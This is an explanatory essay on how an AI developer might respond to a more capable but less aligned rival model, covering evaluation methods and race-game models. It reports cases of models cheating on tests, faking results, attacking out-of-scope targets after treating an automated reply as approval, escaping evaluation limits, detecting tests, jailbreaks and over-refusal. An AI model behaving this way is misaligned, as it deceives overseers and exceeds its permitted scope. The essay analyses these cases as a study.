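# When a rival AI developer releases a more capable but less aligned model: matching it, holding back or criticising it in public

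## The decision a developer faces

Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A handful of them compete for the same customers, and several have published commitments about the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Those commitments become harder to keep when a competitor releases a more capable model with weaker protections. The more careful company can match the release, hold back its own models, criticise the rival in public or combine these responses.

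Suppose a company sells its model to banks and software firms, and a rival releases one that writes better code and finds flaws in other people's programs faster. Within a week, outside testers get the new model to explain how to make a chemical weapon and catch it faking results on jobs it could not finish. The first company's customers ask when they will get something as good, and some ask why its model refuses work that the new one accepts. Investors ask about revenue. Some employees fear falling behind, while others joined because of the company's safety promises and are watching for the first broken one.

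Real companies feel each of these pressures. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Ten weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Customers also have many models to compare. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day period that month.

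### Capability, alignment and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do, as measured on tasks, whether or not anyone should want it done, so skill at breaking into a computer counts, as does skill at repairing one. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can hide weaknesses in particular areas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at release, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job competently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

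Alignment is how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend, including when it isn't being monitored. A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can cause, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send, monitoring its use and restricting who gets access. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Last Week in AI (2026). This limits what users can get from the product but doesn't change how honest or obedient Opus 5.5 is.

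Two Anthropic products show most clearly that models can have different safeguards but nearly the same alignment. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone with a paid subscription and Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Both are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. They therefore share nearly all the tendencies, good or bad, that training gave the model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

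A well-aligned model can have weak safeguards against misuse, so it may never deceive the people it works for and still give a stranger dangerous help. The reverse also happens, as when a model refuses every question about pathogens but tells a programmer that the tests passed when it never ran them. Alignment and safeguards overlap in places, since refusal training changes the model itself as well as what users can get out of it. But a company that asks whether its rival is "less safe" needs to know whether it is asking about alignment or safeguards.

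Gray Swan, a start-up that attacks models to test them, has separate benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for how often an attacker breaks a model's chemical-weapons safeguards and how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) cheats on ordinary work. Models rank differently from test to test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

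A developer can also make a model less dangerous by limiting what it can do. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the change. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified those results. Moonshot had a particular reason to limit the model's abilities because Kimi is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Once those files spread, the developer has little power to restrict access or repair a filter.

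### Misuse risk and misalignment risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch researchers had set GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack the Firefox browser in an offline test. It built working exploits for six recent versions at about $1,000 each. The model did what its operators wanted, which would have been dangerous if they had meant harm.

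Misalignment risk is the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in July 2026 OpenAI models bypassed the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments.

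With misuse, a developer can justify following a rival by appealing to marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway, given the models already available. If an attacker can get the same help from the rival's model today, a second source may add little, and a strict filter may mostly annoy honest customers. For this argument to hold, the rival's model has to be as good at the harmful task, be available to the same people, and stay available to them. The last condition is more secure if people have downloaded the model's weights, which nobody can recall, than if the rival hosts the model itself and can patch it.

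The substitution argument mostly fails for misalignment. A second badly aligned model is another system that can go wrong, in more customers' networks, and the rival's carelessness does not make it less likely to go wrong. The careful company still has a reason to match the rival's capability, because if it does so with a better-aligned model, some customers will use that model instead. This is a reason to build a more capable model, but not to relax any safety standards.

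### The responses, and two meanings of matching

"Matching" a rival can therefore mean reaching its capability, or it can mean lowering safeguards to its level. Neither requires the other. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, eight days after Fable 5.2, and the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, put it level with Fable on Epoch's index. That is matching in capability, and Gray Swan's cheating figures give no sign that OpenAI bought it with worse behaviour. (Eight days is also far too short to train such a model, so the release date may have been a response even though the model was not.)

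A company can lower its safeguards much faster than it can train a model, and the change is harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Either a more precise filter or a looser one would produce that result, so outsiders can't tell from the figure alone which explains it.

Holding back means delaying, limiting or stopping development or release. The restraint is unilateral when the company has no promise that rivals will do the same, and conditional when the company offers or maintains it only if named others join in. A company can also restrict a model's release without withholding it entirely. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings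 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Sometimes a government prompts the restraint. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked it to, and that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

Public criticism is the easiest response and the one most open to suspicion. NDTV reports that American developers, including Anthropic, have warned about weak protections in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Those models also undercut the American developers on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many such safety views are sincerely held but that commercial considerations are a major factor. A developer that criticises others may also face criticism itself. In November 2026, the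 Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers. The signatories included a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

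### Promises, reports and the two races

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Typically, if tests show that a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the company must put certain protections in place before training it further or releasing it. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, committed the company not to train or release models beyond set levels of risk without the required protections. According to Exame, this could have forced Anthropic to pause while competitors continued. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Some frameworks also cover cases where a competitor releases a risky model without comparable protections.

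A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on the day of the release and has chapters on training data, the model's use inside the company and the threats its safeguards are meant to stop. It also covers the tests OpenAI ran to judge whether the model had reached the "High" or "Critical" levels of its framework in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A system card is often the most detailed account of a rival's model available to a competitor, but it is written by the rival.

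People who discuss these choices often describe two races. In a "race to the bottom", a developer sees a rival test less or release sooner and does the same to keep up, until all of them take fewer precautions than any would have chosen alone. In a "race to the top", good practice spreads because customers, recruits and regulators can compare companies, and the laggards have to catch up. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that its tracker will start a race to the top. Both races could be happening at once, for different precautions. A business that buys an agent suffers directly when the agent obeys a criminal's hidden instruction, so it has reason to pay for protection against this. A good bioweapons filter mainly benefits people who are not customers, so buyers have less reason to pay for one.

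### Who is at the frontier, and how long a lead lasts

In late 2026 the leading AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On November 17 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) also train frontier models. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI, which has a separate index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

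Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so a company that appears to be behind a rival may have an unreleased model that is as good or better. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays an account from the news site Axios, whose unnamed sources say both companies have unreleased systems well ahead of their public ones.

Capability leads are usually short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

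Epoch AI counts the lead as having "changed hands" whenever a new model takes first place, even if the same company made both models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, then o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so Epoch recorded two separate leads although OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months. Epoch also counts a new leader however small the rise in the top score. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 missed the lead by 0.3 points, although the error ranges on these estimates span about ten points.

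Epoch's median only runs to June, but the months since fit the pattern. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, held the record for roughly two months until November 9, when Fable 5.2 passed it by 174 to 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Fable 5.2 was then the sole leader for about a week. On the Artificial Analysis ranking, the leader it overtook was Gemini 4 Carbon, not GPT-6 Astra.

If leads are as short as the seven-week figure suggests, a developer that waits three months for better safeguards may find two new models ahead of it instead of one. But short leads also mean that its rival is unlikely to stay ahead for long, so the developer may regain the lead with its next release without dropping any precautions.

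### What the decision turns on

The careful company first has to establish whether the rival's model is more capable at the tasks that matter, and whether its alignment, its safeguards or both are worse. Early impressions can be wrong about any of these.

The developer then has to work out what the rival's release changes, including whether it gives new abilities to people who mean harm. It has to assess any model it would release in response in the same way.

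The company has to choose before it sees how others will respond, which is the hardest thing to know. If it slows down, rivals may do the same or take its customers. They may copy a stronger safeguard, or treat a weakened one as permission to weaken their own. Governments, staff and buyers will also react.

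## Checking whether the rival's model is more capable and less safe

A company that hears its rival's new model is more capable and less safe can check much of this. It can buy access to the model or, if the rival has published the weights, run it on its own machines. Governments and non-profits also test models, sometimes with the developer's help. But small choices in test setup can change which model scores higher.

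### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester has to give both models the same tasks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* described the two as far more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April on a different network, a small and weakly defended one. The like-for-like comparison is with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy.

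Both models also need comparable tools and time. A model that works as an agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that passes it instructions and lets it use tools. A scaffold built for one company's models can handicap another's. Time limits matter as much. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both succeeded in every completed run. A tester who stopped each run at 24 hours would have marked at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures and reported a large gap in ability. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing changes both measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

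Evaluators can test the product as sold or test the model with its filters off. Testing through the public interface measures what a customer or an attacker can get, so it suits questions about misuse. Testing with the filters off is better for assessing alignment, because a filter that blocks a harmful action also hides the model's attempt at it. Outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to switch filters off, unless the model is open-weight.

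Testers also need to measure how hard a model's safeguards are to break, because reporting only that the rival's model "can be jailbroken" doesn't distinguish it from anyone else's. AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined for their first trends report, in December 2025. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

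Models behave differently from one run to the next, so the tester has to repeat each task. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, so a rival that succeeded in 4 of 10 would not be clearly better.

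Rare misbehaviour takes even more runs to rule out. If a model behaves well in all of 10 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence. After 100 clean runs the ceiling falls to about 3%. (This holds only for the scenario in question. A hundred runs of one scenario say little about the next.)

Somebody then has to score both models' results by the same rules, preferably without knowing which model is which. Most testers now use another AI model to do this, so people need to read a sample of its scores.

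The tester also has to check whether the models recognised that they were being tested, because this can skew the results in either direction. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test will look better aligned than it is, while a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid on a live network. The tester can search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the others, or make the setting more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes.

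### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could test them, and both published their findings on August 27.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. A version of Claude played the user and invented situations from 250 starting prompts. The misuse scores average about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model graded the behaviour, in nearly all cases blind to which company had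 made the model.

Anthropic's staff found that o3 was often as well behaved as their own best public models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, often without any pretext. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users when they shouldn't. The differences among OpenAI's own models were therefore at least as important as those between the two companies, and whether OpenAI's models were "less safe" that summer depended on which model was meant.

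The ranking also depended on the auditor. Anthropic ran a second automated auditor 50 times against each model, using many short attempts instead of long conversations. In that test, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models.

OpenAI (2025) had a similar problem with its grader when it put 60 forbidden questions to the models, each in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader. The grader tended to mark a refusal as a failure if the model declined in a nuanced way or steered the user elsewhere, and it made this mistake more often with Claude.

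OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempted a model to break a promise, sabotage its work or lie about what it had done. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of this behaviour overall. The two companies' models hardly differed, although OpenAI had developed the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in one of its own models, o3-mini.

Which models looked too cautious depended on the test. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, which did not allow web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 answered more questions and made more things up. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

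Another problem was that Anthropic's engineers had built the scaffold for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the set-up, which discarded the models' private reasoning between turns. A poor scaffold can make a model look safer by making it less capable overall.

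Both companies warned against treating the results as precise comparisons, and neither tried to establish whose models were more capable. So the exercise is good evidence of how hard it is to compare alignment, but it can't show whether a stronger rival was less safe.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Anthropic couldn't examine much of what it wanted to. It could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work well with it. It tested the models through the API, so we can't tell from the findings how ChatGPT behaved with its additional instructions and filters.

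A company that tests a rival's model without permission knows even less. It can't examine versions that the rival uses internally or hasn't released, or see how closely the rival monitors customers' use and how quickly it acts on warnings. It also can't see how the model was trained, and the model may have done well on a test because the test resembled its training. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to explain which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. A competitor couldn't have learned this by questioning the model.

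Careful testing also takes time. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. That was quick, but the median stay at the top of Epoch's index is only about seven weeks. A developer that waits for independent results will use up much of that time before it responds, though responding sooner means relying on first impressions.

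### An open-weight model that refused nothing

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of a model with weak protections against misuse. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, gave it offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays TechCrunch's account. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of its benchmarks.

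The refusals are good evidence about safeguards, but they make capability harder to compare. If a tester counts refused tasks as failures, the cautious model looks less capable than it is. If the tester drops those tasks, the two models are no longer taking the same test. Comparing capability therefore requires a version of Claude that will attempt the tasks, and only Anthropic can supply one.

SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and AISI also found the two models level on narrow cyber tasks.

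The security company Irregular found a larger weakness on longer tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attacks, though it often completed the early steps.

GLM-5.2 therefore has weaker safeguards than its American competitors but isn't more capable, though the capability gap is closing. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, match closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

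### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty, because it was plainly at the frontier but its alignment is disputed. Before its release, AISI tested it in a simulation with no internet connection and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, switched off. AISI wanted to know whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise or attack outside software it had not been asked to touch. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

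Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the exercise explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

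OpenAI's safety overview, by contrast, concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI counted serious violations across many tasks, while AISI built a situation in which a particular kind of violation was likely. A model could easily become more reliable on average but less reliable in that kind of situation.

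Astra's greater skill may also explain part of the increase. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which require both willingness and ability. On the easy tasks in Irregular's test of real-world hacking, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so Sol may have attempted more attacks than it completed. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models. But the jump from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't show that willingness rose nearly fivefold.

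AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. It still thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI had already had a real incident of its own, which gives this concern some support.

During an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed live internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, so neither model had broken out of containment. The figures are also counts of actions, not rates, and one run could contribute several actions. Still, they make it hard to argue that only OpenAI's models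 behave this way.

### Has any release met the full description?

The decision arises in its pure form only if a rival's model is more capable than the best model from a competitor that puts safety first and does worse than that model on a safety test run under the same conditions. People disagree about which companies put safety first, so it makes sense to look at the comparisons in both directions.

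The Chinese open-weight models are mostly not more capable than the leading American closed models. AISI and CAISI jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed those models on cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered it dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened controls. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

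xAI's Grok 4 is a better candidate on capability, since it led several public benchmarks when it came out in July 2025. Researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing it without a system card. But that is a complaint about disclosure. To show that Grok 4 was less safe, someone would have to compare it under equal conditions with the best OpenAI or Anthropic model of that month, and the two companies' joint exercise covered only their own models.

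GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but the gap was well within the margin of error. AISI's 29.2% doesn't show whether Astra is less safe than Claude, because the test compared Astra with older OpenAI models and not with Claude. Gray Swan later found that OpenAI's model cheated less than Claude on ordinary work, but those figures are for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

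The closest example of a more capable but less safe model comes from AISI's study of cheating in its cyber tests, where models attacked the test infrastructure, searched for answers online or guessed. The Decoder reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.4 had passed 52.4% and Opus 4.7 had passed 48.6%. So GPT-5.4 was more capable than Opus 4.7 and cheated more often, at least in this field.

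This comparison deserves limited weight. GPT-5.4 was not ahead of Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, which passed 68.6% of the expert tasks and cheated least of all. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.7 is under four points, and AISI warns that cheating can inflate a model's score. AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating, and it thinks the details of training matter a great deal. This counts against assuming that stronger models generally behave worse.

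With the roles reversed, Anthropic looks like the less careful company, but the evidence is limited. Its Claude Fable 5 narrowly missed the lead on Epoch's general index, and Mythos 5 took nearly all the actions in AISI's incident, which involved only one challenge.

On this evidence, no release is clearly both more capable and less safe than its rivals. The closest cases depend on one or two cyber tests and involve different companies. A developer that cites a more capable, less safe rival to justify its own choices should at least be able to name the task on which the rival's model is stronger and the test on which it is less safe.

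### Common errors

Many bad comparisons are between one company's filtered product and another's unfiltered model. AISI's 29.2% result for Astra is easy to misuse in this way, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Comparing that figure with Claude's behaviour in an ordinary subscription would be unfair.

The lopsided comparison is the right one only when the question is which model gives an attacker more help. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 and run it without any outside filter, but has to use Claude through Anthropic's service, so the two should be compared as the attacker would find them. This comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is also the worse aligned of the two.

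A missing safety report does not prove that a model is dangerous, though people sometimes treat it as proof. It leaves outsiders with less evidence, and the company may have withheld bad results. But the company may also have tested the model and published nothing, or tested very little and happened to release a safe model. A rival that suspects a problem can run its own tests on the public version. A long report does not establish that a model is safe either. OpenAI's amended system card for Astra acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

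Some tests are run by organisations with a stake in the result. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had created and the model could not have seen in training. CAISI is part of the US government and has its own reasons to be interested in Chinese models, but AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's cyber abilities.

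Results from a company with a stake in the outcome can still be useful, especially when they go against its interests. Anthropic had no commercial reason to announce that o3 was as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI gained nothing by disclosing that its grader had been unfair to Claude. Those findings deserve more trust than a company's announcement that its new model is the safest yet.

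## What models of races predict

Economists treat the choice between racing and holding back as a game, a situation in which each firm's best move depends on what the others do. Their models can show which facts would make matching a rival sensible or mistaken, though they can't forecast what a particular company will do.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose two equally strong firms each decide whether to race ahead with a more capable model or hold back. If both hold back, each earns $6 billion. If only one races, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. If both race, neither gains a lead, the extra spending reduces profits, and each earns $4 billion. The table shows profits in billions, with Firm A's first.

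| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Firm A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Racing earns Firm A an extra $2 billion whatever Firm B does, and Firm B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get $4 billion each, although each would have got $6 billion if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The model can also include a shared danger. If either firm races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. Expected profits then fall by 40% unless both firms hold back.

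| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | 6, 6 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| Firm A races | 4.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 |

Firm A now prefers to hold back if Firm B does, because $6 billion is more than $4.8 billion. But if Firm B races, Firm A still does better by racing too. This is an assurance game, in which both firms may hold back or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. With these figures, Firm A should hold back if it thinks Firm B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

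The two tables describe the same market at different levels of risk. Once the chance of disaster passes 25%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if it has proof that its rival will hold back, so restraint requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival intends to hold back can be enough. In both games, racing is the best reply to a rival that will race regardless. But a new release shows only that the rival has raced so far, and the rival might still stop if others did.

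In another version, a firm always does better by holding back. Suppose the chance of disaster is 75% if both firms race and 40% if only one does. If both race, each expects $1 billion, but a firm that holds back while its rival races expects $1.2 billion.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to set out the case for racing, which it then disputes, and cautions that only the order of the numbers matters. The order is enough to tell which game the firms are in, but the 50% threshold depends on the numbers themselves, which nobody knows for real companies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

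When company leaders say they would support a joint pause, that doesn't settle which game they are in, because firms in either game would rather all hold back than all race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well. It would be more telling to know whether a company would keep to a pause if it could carry on in secret while its rivals stopped.

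### How a lead turns into safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a version in which each firm has a capability, c, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions. Each firm chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score wins, and if the winner causes a disaster, every firm gets nothing.

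Suppose two firms have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, know each other's capabilities, and care only about winning. The stronger firm can choose a safety level of up to 0.3, the size of its lead, and still win. If it chose 0.4, its score would fall to 1.1, and the weaker firm could win by cutting its own safety below 0.1. So the stronger firm chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the firms were equally capable, neither could choose any safety level above zero without letting the other win.

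Armstrong and his co-authors also found that risk rises as firms learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In a small example, two firms each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting it definitely raises the risk of disaster and only modestly improves their average chance of winning. If each knows only its own, it sets safety at half its capability, and the chance of disaster averages 33%. If each knows both, the average is 42%, because firms that know they are close have the most to gain from a small cut in safety.

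This is awkward for a company that tests its rival's models, since finding out that the rival is close could tempt it to take fewer precautions. But most of the increase in the example comes from firms learning about themselves. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the three figures are 50%, 67% and 67%, and learning about the rival adds nothing. The firms also choose their safety levels only once, so they can't see a rival slow down and do the same, which is the main way information could reduce risk.

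### More competitors, and racing at a loss

The risk of a disaster that hits everyone can be a weak deterrent to racing. In the assurance game above, if the rival races, Firm A would still race even if the chance of disaster were 90%, because it would expect $0.4 billion from racing and $0.2 billion from holding back. The risk reduces both figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

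Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a more extreme version of this. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

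Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed, so a new entrant can make the whole industry less careful even if it never takes the lead. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size.

The same model predicts that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors will slow down too. An announcement alone would not be enough, because rivals need a reason to believe that the company will keep its word when they pull ahead.

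*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It combines a shared catastrophe with a large advantage for whoever comes first, and its players race however large the catastrophe would be. In the payoff tables, this result holds only if a firm that stops alone can't lower the risk much. A developer that is well ahead may be able to lower it a lot by stopping, since nobody else is yet building anything as dangerous.

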